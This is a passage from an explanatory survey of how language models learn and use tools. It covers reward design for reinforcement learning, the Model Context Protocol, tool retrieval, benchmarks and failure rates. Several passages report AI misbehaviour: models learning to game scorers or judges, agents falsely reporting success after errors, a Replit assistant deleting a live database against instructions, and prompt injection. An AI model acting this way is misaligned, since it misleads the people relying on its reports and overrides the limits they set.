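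If the reference call converts dollars to dirhams and the model's call converts dollars to euros, the model earns 4 of the 5 possible points, so R = 1.8. The format point brings the reward to 2.8 out of a maximum of 4. A well-formatted call to an unrelated tool, with no input names in common, would get a reward of −2.

Partial credit is useful when no attempt is fully right, as often happens early in training. If four such attempts score 2.8, 2.8, −2 and −2, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. An all-or-nothing reward, such as the one *MATCH* attributes to the 2025 method Tool-N1, would make all four advantages 0.

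However, training can reinforce a near miss. If the scores are 4, 2.8, −2 and −2, the call for euros, which scores 2.8, has an advantage of about +0.77, so it becomes more likely even though it is wrong. With a payment tool, a near miss could send the right amount to the wrong account.

Qian and colleagues report that this reward raised scores by 17% over the untrained models and by 15% over supervised fine-tuning. They also found that rewarding longer reasoning could make performance worse.

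Reference calls can be wrong, and scorers that rely on them can reject correct attempts. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning*, took tasks from Qian and colleagues' test data and read the 20 model-written attempts that a rule-based scorer had rejected. Ten were correct. In seven of those, the scorer had been too strict about exact matches, and in the other three, the reference call was malformed. A model trained on such scores learns to match the reference even where another call would work.

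Other rewards discourage needless calls. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) divide the accuracy score by 1 + 0.25 × (number of extra calls), so two extra calls reduce it by a third. If such a penalty is large compared with the reward for a correct result, the model may score best by skipping a check or answering from memory. To guard against this, *Tool-R0* averages the score over all the expected calls, so leaving one out lowers the score.

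Rewarding tool use for its own sake has the opposite problem. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, subtract 0.02 from a maximum reward of 1 if an attempt contains no search. Even this small penalty can have a large effect, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose four attempts are all wrong but well formatted, and only the first two contain a search. The rewards are 0.20, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.18, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if the first two had been right. On questions it can't answer, the model could learn to search whether or not searching helps.

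A more careful approach is to find out first where tools help. *ToolVision* (2026) tests a model on questions about images, both with and without tools, before reinforcement learning begins. It then rewards tool use only on the questions where tools helped.

Long and colleagues go further and score each call. A stronger model lists the evidence needed to answer each training question. A judge model then checks whether a call is aimed at something on the list and whether the trained model extracts that evidence from the result. Calls that match nothing or repeat an earlier goal lose points. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 60.6% on four tests that require searching for facts about images, compared with 58.1% for the best rival agent. But the judge relies partly on the trained model's own description of what each call is for, so the model might learn to write better descriptions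 without choosing better calls.

### Supervised or reinforcement training

The most systematic comparison of the two methods is *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, in which Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three public datasets of tool calls (xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive) and a mixture of all three. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, or supervised fine-tuning on half the data followed by GRPO on the other half. An answer counted as correct only if it reproduced every reference call.

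When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, supervised fine-tuning was best in 15 of 18 cases. When they came from different datasets, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 cases and supervised fine-tuning in 19, but GRPO's average lead was less than one point. Combining the two methods was rarely best in either setting.

The average is small, but it combines large differences in both directions. The table gives accuracy on the xLAM test, averaged over the six model sizes. Before any of this training, the models averaged 73.7%.

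| Training data | Supervised | GRPO | Supervised, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 87.8% | 83.2% | 84.4% |
| Glaive | 64.8% | 76.5% | 65.1% |
| ToolACE | 75.3% | 62.6% | 62.0% |
| Mixture | 82.5% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

Models trained to imitate examples from Glaive did worse on xLAM than they had before training, which fits the usual complaint that imitation transfers poorly. Most Glaive examples involve no tool call, while xLAM examples often need several at once. Models trained on Glaive with GRPO, which learns from reward, avoided this decline. When the training data was ToolACE, however, GRPO did the damage. Three of the six models scored below 60% and the other three above 73%, with no clear relation to size, so unstable training may be the cause. Training on a mix of the datasets was safer than relying on either method to transfer from one dataset to another.

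These results seem to contradict Qian and colleagues, who found reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning. The kind of fine-tuning may explain much of the disagreement. Laskar and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. They also fine-tuned all the parameters of the 4-billion-parameter model. On xLAM, this full fine-tuning scored 80.4%, compared with 83.3% for reinforcement learning with GRPO and 88.0% for LoRA. The order was the same on the other two datasets.

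GRPO also had the advantage of more computation per example, which Laskar and colleagues did not equalise. However, their tests only compared the models' calls with reference calls. Reinforcement learning might do better on long tasks with working tools, where a model has to recover from its own mistakes.

### Wasted computation and misleading baselines

In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the computation in GRPO training is useful. For up to 80% of tasks, every attempt got the same reward, so all the advantages were zero. Updating the model also took three to five times as much computation as generating the attempts.

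Two changes let training reach the same performance 1.7 times as fast on single requests and 2.6 times as fast on longer conversations. The first was to skip a task temporarily once the model had got every attempt at it right, since it usually continued to do so. The second was to generate many attempts but train only on those with the highest and lowest rewards.

Liu and colleagues also found that better instructions can raise scores more than training does, which casts doubt on many reported gains. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls, Qwen3-4B scored 22.7 with the standard instructions. Adding a few sentences of advice about multi-turn conversations raised this to 37.2, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.4. Compared only with the score under the standard instructions, training would have appeared to add 16.7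 points instead of 2.2. Small changes to how the software lays out the conversation history changed scores by another 6 to 8 points.

The trained model improved more on a second test, ACEBench, where its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.5%. But both figures are for that test's default instructions, so better instructions might have achieved some of this gain without training.

More realistic training data didn't always help either. In a controlled comparison with 700 examples of each kind, training on multi-turn conversations lowered the multi-turn score from 22.7 to 15.9, while training on single requests lowered it only to 20.2. Liu and colleagues suspect that early errors in the conversations made the later steps misleading examples.

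### Training without human examples

Tool-R0 trains a model without an existing dataset. Acikgoz and colleagues start with two copies of the same model, a generator and a solver. The generator writes a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call, and the solver attempts the task eight times. The generator earns the full difficulty reward if the solver succeeds in 25% to 75% of attempts, less if the task is easier or harder, and nothing if every attempt fails. The software then filters 10,000 generated tasks down to 2,000, the solver trains on those, and the cycle repeats.

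After three rounds of Tool-R0 training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 24.85% to 47.84% on average over five tests. Fine-tuning the same model on existing datasets reached at most 46.06%, with Qian and colleagues' data. Tool-R0's small lead may be even smaller, because its five listed scores average 47.3%. It led by 83.0% to 72.8% on one test and trailed by 50.6% to 62.0% on another.

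Larger models gained less, with the 3-billion-parameter version rising from 43.97% to 48.50%. This suggests that self-play mostly brings out abilities the larger model already shows. The method also has no outside check on correctness. It keeps a task only if the solver's answers are consistent with the generator's, but two copies of one model can make the same mistake.

Ye and colleagues train a model with GRPO, first with three worked examples in the prompt, then with two, then with none. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 40.2% on five sets of questions, compared with 31.1% for Search-R1. The comparison is probably unfair, because the Search-R1 scores are identical to those Jin and colleagues published. Those came from searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, whereas Ye and colleagues describe using live Google results.

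The method is also fragile. Adding a stage with one example, which should have made the transition more gradual, cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score on TriviaQA from 75.4% to 20.8% because the model learned to stop searching too early.

Training with real tools can be expensive, and it can do harm when the tools make payments or bookings. Tang and colleagues therefore simulate everything outside the model being trained. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, generates the tasks, simulates the user and the tools' replies, and scores the attempts. The tools need only names and descriptions, because no program has to run. Even if a simulated weather service reports the wrong weather, the model being trained can learn to supply the right city and date and to read the reply correctly. Tasks get harder as the trained model's average reward rises.

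Qwen3-8B improved even when it trained in an environment simulated by another copy of itself. Its multi-turn score on the Berkeley leaderboard rose from 39.9 to 46.4, slightly above the 44.5 it reached with EnvScaler, a method in which proprietary models write working software environments. Training took 30 hours, compared with 170 for EnvScaler. A model can learn from its own copy partly because the simulator has access to the user's goal and the tools the task calls for, which the model being trained has to infer.

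The simulated scorer agreed with a rule-based one on 87% of attempts. But the rule-based scorer rejected 28% of the attempts that the simulated one approved, though some of these rejections may be errors in the rules. A model trained against such a scorer could learn to produce wrong attempts that the scorer approves. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that an 8-billion-parameter simulator may be unable to create or judge tasks with many tools and many turns.

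Tang and colleagues' experiments also conflict with earlier results. When they applied Qian and colleagues' method to Qwen3-4B, its multi-turn score fell from 32.1 to 13.0. Qian and colleagues had reported gains on the older Qwen2.5 models, which were less skilled with tools and so had less to lose. Tang and colleagues' starting score of 32.1 is also well above the 22.7 that Liu and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B on the same leaderboard. That gap is larger than most of the gains either group attributes to training.

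The studies also disagree about whether reinforcement learning needs supervised training first. According to *ToolVision*, reinforcement learning in practice mainly sharpens what supervised training has already introduced. Ye and colleagues got good results without a supervised stage, and Laskar and colleagues found that adding one rarely helped. Acikgoz and colleagues reversed the order and found that three rounds of self-play followed by fine-tuning on ToolACE did better than either method alone.

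### What the leading companies disclose

None of these experiments trained a leading commercial model. Qin and colleagues complained in 2023 that it was unclear how such models had learned to use tools, and later papers by company researchers haven't made it clear. Two of the Search-R1 researchers worked at Google and most of Liu and colleagues' team worked at Amazon, but both groups trained Alibaba's open models instead of their employers' own. Google published before-and-after scores for FunctionGemma, but that model is tiny. The largest model that Laskar and colleagues trained had 32 billion parameters, so their ranking of the methods may not hold for much larger commercial systems.

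## How applications connect tools to a model

A general model can use a tool built after its training ended by following the tool's description in its context. Training on calls to many different tools teaches a model to use new tools this way, which is probably why ToolLLaMA did no worse with unfamiliar tools than with familiar ones. A developer can therefore add a tool by writing a short description of it, without retraining the model.

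### A schema and a call

The description is usually a schema, which both the model and ordinary software can read. This one describes the currency tool from the earlier example, with only three currencies to keep it short. It follows the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools and data to models.

```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "description": "Converts an amount at the current market rate",
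  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "from": { "type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "EUR", "MAD"] },
      "to": { "type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "EUR", "MAD"] }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "from", "to"]
  }
}
```

A valid call names the tool and gives its inputs:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "arguments": { "amount": 250, "from": "USD", "to": "MAD" }
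}
```

The amount has to be a number, each currency has to be one of the three codes, and no input may be missing. Software can check all of this without knowing what the user wanted.

### Constrained decoding

A model might still write "dollars" where the schema requires "USD", or leave out a bracket. Constrained decoding prevents such errors while the model is writing. At each step, software works out the set V of tokens that could continue a valid call. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

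p′(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y), summing over all y in V

Suppose the model has reached the value of `from`, and each currency code is a single token. In this invented example, it gives "USD" a probability of 0.60, "dollars" 0.25, "EUR" 0.05 and "MAD" 0.02, with the remaining 0.08 spread over other tokens. Only the three currency codes are permitted, so the probability of every other token, including "dollars", falls to zero. The codes' probabilities add up to 0.67, and dividing each by that total raises "USD" to 0.90 (0.60 / 0.67), "EUR" to 0.07 and "MAD" to 0.03.

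Constrained decoding guarantees that a call has the correct form, but the values in it can still be wrong. For example, the call is still valid if the model swaps the two currencies. Constrained decoding can also hide a mistake. Suppose the user asks about British pounds, which the tool doesn't support, and the model starts a call anyway. The software rules out "GBP", so the model has to write one of the three permitted codes. The host program would have rejected a call with "GBP", but it accepts this one, and the user gets a conversion from the wrong currency.

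Some errors appear only when the tool runs. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page gives the example of a travel request with a departure date in the past. The date can be in the right format, but whether it is acceptable depends on today's date. The server should return an error that explains the problem, and the host program should show it to the model so that the model can try again. A call that books the wrong flight produces no such error if that flight is available.

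### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. A company published a description of its API, and ChatGPT could read the description and call the API during a conversation. Plugins worked only inside ChatGPT. In June 2023, OpenAI added function calling for developers building their own applications. Developers sent schemas describing their functions along with the user's request. A model fine-tuned for function calling returned the name of a function and its inputs, and the developer's code ran the function.

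Function calling gave models a defined way to call a tool, but developers still had to write code to connect each application to each tool, and the call format varied between AI companies. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to replace these separate connectors. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support the following month.

If N applications each need the same M tools, they need N × M separate connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of N + M implementations. Ten applications and 20 tools need 200 connectors without the protocol and 30 implementations with it. An eleventh application adds 20 connectors without the protocol and one implementation with it. A single application with 20 tools gains nothing, since it needs 20 connectors without the protocol and 21 implementations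 with it.

The calculation assumes that every connector takes the same amount of work, and it leaves out all other work. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement says that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, the rules and logins that control who may use what. A shared protocol can standardise part of this, but each company still has to decide who gets access, such as which employees' agents may read payroll records.

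### Host, client and server

The Model Context Protocol architecture page describes three components. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chatbot or coding assistant. It communicates with the model, keeps the conversation and controls permissions. Servers offer the tools and can run on the user's computer or remotely. The host creates a separate client for each server, and that client exchanges messages only with that server.

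Besides tools, a server can offer resources, which are readable data such as files, and prompts, which are templates for instructions. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the schemas of the tools available to that user. When the model writes a call, the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server runs the tool and returns a result, an error, or a request for more input, such as the user's confirmation.

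By design, a server receives only the information it needs and can't see the whole conversation or the other servers. But the model receives the results from all of them and can copy text from one server's result into a call to another. This matters for prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows instructions contained in a result. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

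### What happens when a session opens

Until July 2026, a client had to open a session before it could do any of this. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) page, the client first sent an `initialize` request with its protocol version and the optional features it supported. The server replied with its own features and either the same version or another it supported. If the client couldn't use that version, it was supposed to disconnect. Otherwise, it sent an `initialized` message, and normal requests could begin.

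This worked well for one application and one program on the same computer. But large services run many copies of a server and send each request to whichever copy is free. In *MCP 2026-07-28*, Jaiswal (2026) explains that a session tied the client to the copy that had opened it, unless all the copies shared a record of their sessions. If the connection dropped, the client had to start again.

The current specification, dated July 28, 2026, has no opening exchange and no sessions. Every request includes the protocol version and the client's identity and features, so any copy of the server can handle it. A client can get a server's features beforehand with a `server/discover` request, but it doesn't have to.

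Some tasks, such as filling a shopping basket, still need information to carry over from one call to the next. The server can create a basket and return an identifier, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, for the model to include in later calls. The Model Context Protocol maintainers found that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. However, the order now depends on the model copying the identifier correctly.

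### Who runs MCP and how many people use it

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the nonprofit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The fund's other founding projects came from OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic said that the protocol's maintainers would continue to run it under the same governance, so the donation probably affected ownership more than daily decisions. The fund had 305 member organisations by October 22, 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Under a policy introduced with the July specification, the maintainers must keep a feature working for at least twelve months after deciding to retire it.

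At the time of the donation, the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog reported 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the software packages for building MCP clients and servers. By July 2026, monthly downloads were over 400 million according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and close to half a billion according to the maintainers. In November, Anthropic put the figure above 700 million (Faisal, *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, 2026).

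Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems can download the same package every time they rebuild a program. Tool calls are better evidence. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, though that increase is hard to judge without the starting number. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, gave a more concrete figure. Its director of AI strategy said in the July release announcement that agents now made nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

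### When there are thousands of tools

Once tools are easy to connect, their descriptions can fill the context. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, cite a case where connecting five common services, including GitHub and Slack, added 58 tool definitions, which took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had written anything. Their company, Arcade.dev, offers about 8,200 tools with definitions totalling 1.76 million tokens, too many for any model they tested. The host also has to resend the whole list every turn, and models tend to choose less accurately from longer lists.

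Tool retrieval shortens the list of tools by ranking them against a piece of text, such as the user's request. BM25, a common method that needs no training, counts the words a tool's description shares with the request and gives rarer words more weight. Dense retrieval converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can match "send money" with "transfer funds". Tool search makes retrieval itself a tool, so the model can look for other tools partway through a task.

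Arcade's system gives the model four tools, which search for other tools, run them, list the available applications and handle authorization. Their definitions take up 993 tokens in total. When the model describes a task, the system combines BM25 with dense retrieval to find candidate tools. Another model then compares the best candidates with the task more closely, and the system returns the definitions of the top five.

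On ToolRet, a public test with 44,453 tools, the system ranked every necessary tool in the top ten for 45.2% of requests, compared with 28.8% for BM25. In trials with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the first search found every necessary tool in 304 of 327 sessions. But those searches covered only 100 tools, so they don't show that the system would do as well with Arcade's full catalogue. Most of the misses occurred because the agent didn't ask for everything it needed, and only one of the 24 missing calls was due to a ranking error.

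Partee and colleagues also compared the cost of tool search with that of listing all 100 tools on every turn.

| Agent | Change in input tokens | Change in total bill | Tasks completed with search | Tasks completed with full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | −17.2% | −5.5% | 276 of 327 | 273 of 327 |
| Claude Code | −39.6% | −21.8% | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

The bill fell by less than the token count because of caching. When the start of the context is the same as before, the AI company can reuse earlier work and charge less for it. For the model used with Codex, repeated tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, so leaving out an unchanging list of tools saves less money than its length suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the Codex bill ran from a 12.0% saving to a 1.3% increase. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the search system also kept very long tool results out of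 the context, which the full-list version didn't do, so some of that saving didn't come from finding tools.

Every search adds a turn in which the host resends the conversation. Codex tasks with one search used a median of 28.2% less input than with the full list, but tasks with three searches used 32.3% more, and those with four or more used 43.8% more. Short lookups with 8 to 37 tools used 22.0% more. Partee and colleagues estimate that the full list uses less input when there are fewer than about 25 to 28 tools. Arcade's customers typically start with about 30 tools, so many would save little by switching to search. For them, the main benefit would be access to tools they hadn't thought to include.

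### Small models that choose the tools

A separate, smaller model can choose the tools. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to split a request into steps, search for each step with BM25, and pick one tool from up to 15 candidates. Success rose as the number of candidates increased to 20 but didn't improve further with 30, since a longer list is more likely to contain the right tool but also has more wrong ones.

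The models first imitated examples written by a larger model, then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward for splitting a request combines two measures:

precision = steps matched to a needed tool / all steps

recall = (1 / N) × Σ (1 / ρ)

N is the number of tools needed, and ρ is the position of a matched tool in the search results for its step. Suppose a request needs two tools and the model writes three steps. One step finds the first tool in first place, another finds the second tool in second place, and the remaining step finds neither. Precision is 2/3 = 0.67, and recall is (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.75 / (0.67 + 0.75) = 0.71. The model can raise the reward by dropping the useless step or wording the others so that the right tools rank higher.

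The trained 8-billion-parameter model chose exactly the right set of tools for 41.5% of requests. Llama-4-Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters, reached 30.6% using the best of four prompting methods. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 37.6%. The supervised stage helped in this case, since the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 35.7% with reinforcement learning alone.

The skill partly transferred to new collections of tools. On a larger collection from the same marketplace, where only about 9% of the tools overlapped with the training set, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.8%, against 20.8% for the best prompted Llama. It also scored higher on two tests where each request needed one tool. On TaskBench, where requests from new fields need several tools, it did worse, scoring 72.8% against 80.6%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that splitting up a request requires some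 knowledge of its field.

Their method also assumes that no step needs the output of another, which is often untrue in office work. To edit a customer's record, for example, an agent may first have to look up the record's number. Of the 1,181 tools Partee and colleagues counted in Arcade's own toolkits, 504 needed an identifier that only an earlier call could supply. A user asking for the edit is unlikely to mention the lookup, so a selector that works only from the request could easily leave out the lookup tool.

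### Letting the model write code

A model can write a short program that makes many tool calls, instead of making them one by one. The host runs the program in a restricted environment and returns only the program's printed output to the model. This extends the program-aided approach of *PAL* from arithmetic to any tool.

Suppose an assistant has to convert 40 invoices into dirhams and report the total. The context starts at 2,000 tokens, and each call with its result adds 200 (again, invented figures). If the model makes one call per turn, it needs 41 turns, including the final answer, and processes

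41 × 2,000 + 200 × (0 + 1 + … + 40) = 246,000 input tokens

If the model writes all 40 calls in one turn, it processes 2,000 tokens in that turn and 10,000 in the next, or 12,000 in total. If it instead writes a program that loops through the invoices, and the program and its printed total take 300 tokens, it processes 2,000 tokens and then 2,300, or 4,300 in total. Most of the saving in this example comes from making the calls together. The program saves further tokens by keeping the 40 results out of the context, and it also does the addition.

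Keeping tool results out of the model's context saves more when the results are long. In 1,465 real calls that Partee and colleagues examined, the average result was 14,319 tokens. Their system replaced the largest results with short digests that the agent could expand when needed, which cut the average to 2,909. On Claude Code tasks with large results, digests and tool search together lowered the cost by up to 40.0%. The model didn't have to write code for this, but writing a program that prints only a total has a similar effect.

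The drawback is that the model decides on later calls before it sees the earlier results, which is the problem ReAct was meant to solve. If one invoice has the wrong currency, the program will convert it anyway, and the error won't be visible in the printed total. A host that requires approval for payments also has to stop the program at each one. A person who approves the program beforehand may not know which suppliers it will pay.

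### Tools with missing documentation

All of these methods rely on descriptions that may be incomplete. Hallinan and colleagues tested the effect of this on simple tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard by replacing the tools' names with meaningless ones and removing parts of their documentation. Agents given a description of each tool but no information about its inputs scored 0, because they kept calling the tools without any inputs. With complete documentation, they scored 0.95.

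The researchers then had an agent attempt the task and another model rewrite the tool descriptions using the record of the agent's calls, results and error messages. They repeated this until the descriptions stopped changing, which took fewer than three rounds on average. The score rose from 0 to 0.86, although neither model had access to the correct answers.

Learning from use helped less when the tools gave no clear sign of a mistake. A missing input usually causes an error message, but the wrong search engine returns less useful pages. In one test, GPT-5 played chess by choosing among tools that each specialised in a different stage of the game. It chose the best tool 23.5% of the time without documentation, 40.1% after practice and 64.4% with full documentation. In another, it answered difficult questions using a general search tool and several others that each covered a different subject.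 Without documentation, practice raised its accuracy only from 21.8% to 22.1%, compared with 27.8% with full documentation.

### Working through the screen

Some software, especially older business software, has no API for an agent to call. An agent can instead use the same screen as a person. Anthropic first offered this to developers in October 2024 as "computer use". The host program sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking at a given position or typing text. The host carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. WebGPT worked in a similar way in 2021, but only with web pages converted to text.

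A schema for controlling programs through the screen needs only a few actions, such as click, type and scroll, to operate nearly any program, but tasks take more steps. Entering an invoice might take one call through an API but a dozen clicks and keystrokes on a screen, and the model has to interpret a new image after most of them. Checking calls against the schema also won't catch a misplaced click, because the call is still valid.

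## Where tool calls fail and how often they succeed

A tool call can match its schema and still be the wrong call, and an agent can also fail by never calling a tool. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, to measure how often these failures happen.

### What three benchmarks test

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard mainly tests whether a model writes the correct function call. The model gets a request and descriptions of the available functions, and software checks its call. According to *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), each request in the leaderboard's early version contained all the information the model needed. The leaderboard now also has a section with multi-turn conversations, which Liu and colleagues used in their training experiments.

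τ-bench, pronounced "tau-bench", tests whole customer-service conversations. The agent has a document of company rules and tools for reading and changing a database, and another language model plays the customer. There are 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one airline task, the customer wants to fly to a different city on a basic economy ticket. The rules forbid changing such a ticket, but they allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should offer to cancel it and book a new one.

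At the end of the conversation, software compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced. It also checks that the agent gave the customer the required facts. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct, so nobody has to judge the conversation itself. An agent that breaks a rule, for instance by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, can still pass.

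*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find and combine tools that the request doesn't name. Its 1,000 tasks use 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools in total. In each task, the agent sees 10 to 25 tools, including several similar ones that it doesn't need. Most tasks take three to six calls to at least two servers.

The correct answer to an MCP-Atlas task consists of several factual claims. A judge model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives the agent 1 point for each claim its answer gets right, 0.5 for each it gets partly right and 0 for the rest. The agent passes if the average is at least 0.75. On a sample of 100 tasks, the judge agreed with the majority of three people 78% of the time. The tasks only require reading information, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can safely send messages or change records.

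### Failures in the order they arise

Bandi and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the main cause of each task's failure. The MCP-Atlas percentages below are shares of those failures, averaged over 13 models. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues read 36 online-shop failures by GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in 2024.

An agent can fail at the start by making no tool call when it needs one. This was the most common failure in MCP-Atlas, at 36.0% of the total. The agent gave up or answered without using any tools, although the tasks were impossible to solve from memory.

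A needless call wastes time and money, and can do harm if the tool changes something. *To Call or Not to Call* found that models often use a calculator for multiplications they could do unaided. But neither MCP-Atlas nor τ-bench penalises extra lookups, so their scores don't show how common needless calls are in longer tasks.

When an agent does need a tool, it can pick the wrong one. One MCP-Atlas task asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising, then for the start date and location of the user's most successful advertising campaign. The model GLM 4.5 found the abstract. It then looked for the campaign in a memory server that held only records about a construction company, and told the user it couldn't find the data. The data was in Notion, a note-taking service that the agent could have searched. The model got two of the five claims right, for a score of 0.4.

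Bandi and colleagues describe wrong tool selection as the most common failure, but their detailed breakdown has no category for it, so its frequency is unclear. In τ-bench, 25% of the GPT-4o failures were wrong decisions, in which the agent misunderstood the rules and made the wrong type of call. For example, a shop's rules allow only one exchange per order, so the agent must collect all the items to be exchanged before it calls the tool. GPT-4o exchanged one item immediately and could not exchange the other.

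Wrong arguments, meaning wrong inputs to the right tool, accounted for 14.2% of failures in MCP-Atlas. The share was 24% to 28% in finance and coding, where details such as ticker symbols and command syntax have to be exact. In one τ-bench shop task, a customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter, and GPT-4o chose the wrong lamp. Models sometimes invent inputs. GPT-4o averaged 0.46 calls per shop task with an identifier that didn't exist, and the older GPT-3.5 averaged 2.08.

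Even after a correct call, the model can misread the result. In 8.5% of MCP-Atlas failures, the calls were right but the final answer was wrong or included invented information. The share was highest in data analysis, at 14.0%, where models used the wrong units or combined figures incorrectly. The tool's result can also be wrong. *Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray tool that detects an enlarged heart but misses fluid around the lungs, while another tool does the reverse. An agent that always calls the tool with the best average performance will repeat that tool's mistakes.

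On longer tasks, the agent can lose track of its plan. In 25.8% of MCP-Atlas failures, it completed only part of the task, and in another 3.0% it skipped steps. In τ-bench, 19% of GPT-4o's failures were of this kind. One customer asked the agent to correct the address on all their orders, and it stopped after checking one.

Finally, an agent can report success when it has failed, for instance by telling a customer that a refund has gone through after the call returned an error. This is worse than an open failure because the customer has no reason to check. Such an agent would fail the task in τ-bench, since the database would lack the refund, but neither benchmark counts false reports separately.

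Better models fail less at every stage, but their remaining failures tend to come later. In the MCP-Atlas paper, problems with choosing and calling tools, including making no call, caused 68.5% of failures for the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 47.5% for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5. Misunderstanding the task or stopping early caused 22.5% of Gemini's failures and 36.0% of Claude's, but Claude failed this way on a smaller share of all tasks, about 14% compared with 22%.

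### How errors compound

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happens in the other steps. Then all n steps succeed with probability

pⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the chance that 20 steps all succeed is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 99% per step, it is 82%, and reaching 90% requires about 99.5% per step. A gain of a few points per step, hardly noticeable on a single lookup, can therefore make an agent usable for a long task.

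This calculation treats every error as final, but an agent can often notice an error and repair it. If it repairs a share r of its errors before they affect the outcome, the chance that a step ends well rises to

p + (1 − p) × r

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.95 and recovers from a mistake with probability r = 0.8, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. Recovery raises the agent's chance of finishing 20 steps from 36% to 82%, even though it makes mistakes at the same rate.

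Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how well agents recover when tools fail. They make tools time out or return errors, then divide each agent's accuracy under these conditions by its normal accuracy. The 13 agents on the *τ-bench (airline, original)* page of Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for agents, kept between 86% and 100% of their accuracy on the airline tasks. The agents presumably retried the call or found another way to get the information.

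A timeout is easy to notice, though. A valid call with the wrong values produces no error, so r is probably much lower for such mistakes, and it is zero for actions that nobody can undo. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Errors can also be dependent because one leads to another, as Qin and colleagues saw with ChatGPT. For a given average error rate, this clustering concentrates the errors in fewer runs, so a run is more likely to contain none. But it also makes a run that has gone wrong harder to rescue.

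### Average success and pass^k

Average success is the chance that an agent completes a task in a single attempt. A company that gets the same kind of request thousands of times also needs to know whether the agent will succeed every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k". It is the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

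C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts. There are six ways to choose two of the four, and three of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5.

An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the same example, every pair contains a success, so pass@2 is 1. This measure suits programming when software can test each attempt and keep one that works. It is less useful for customer service, where the agent usually gets one chance with each customer.

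Agents with the same average success can have very different values of pass^k. A steady agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and never completes the others would have an average success of 60% and a pass^8 of 60%. An erratic agent with a 60% chance on every task would have the same average, but its pass^8 would be 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. A company could use the steady agent by sending the other 40% of tasks to people, but it couldn't do this with the erratic agent because it wouldn't know in advance which attempts would fail.

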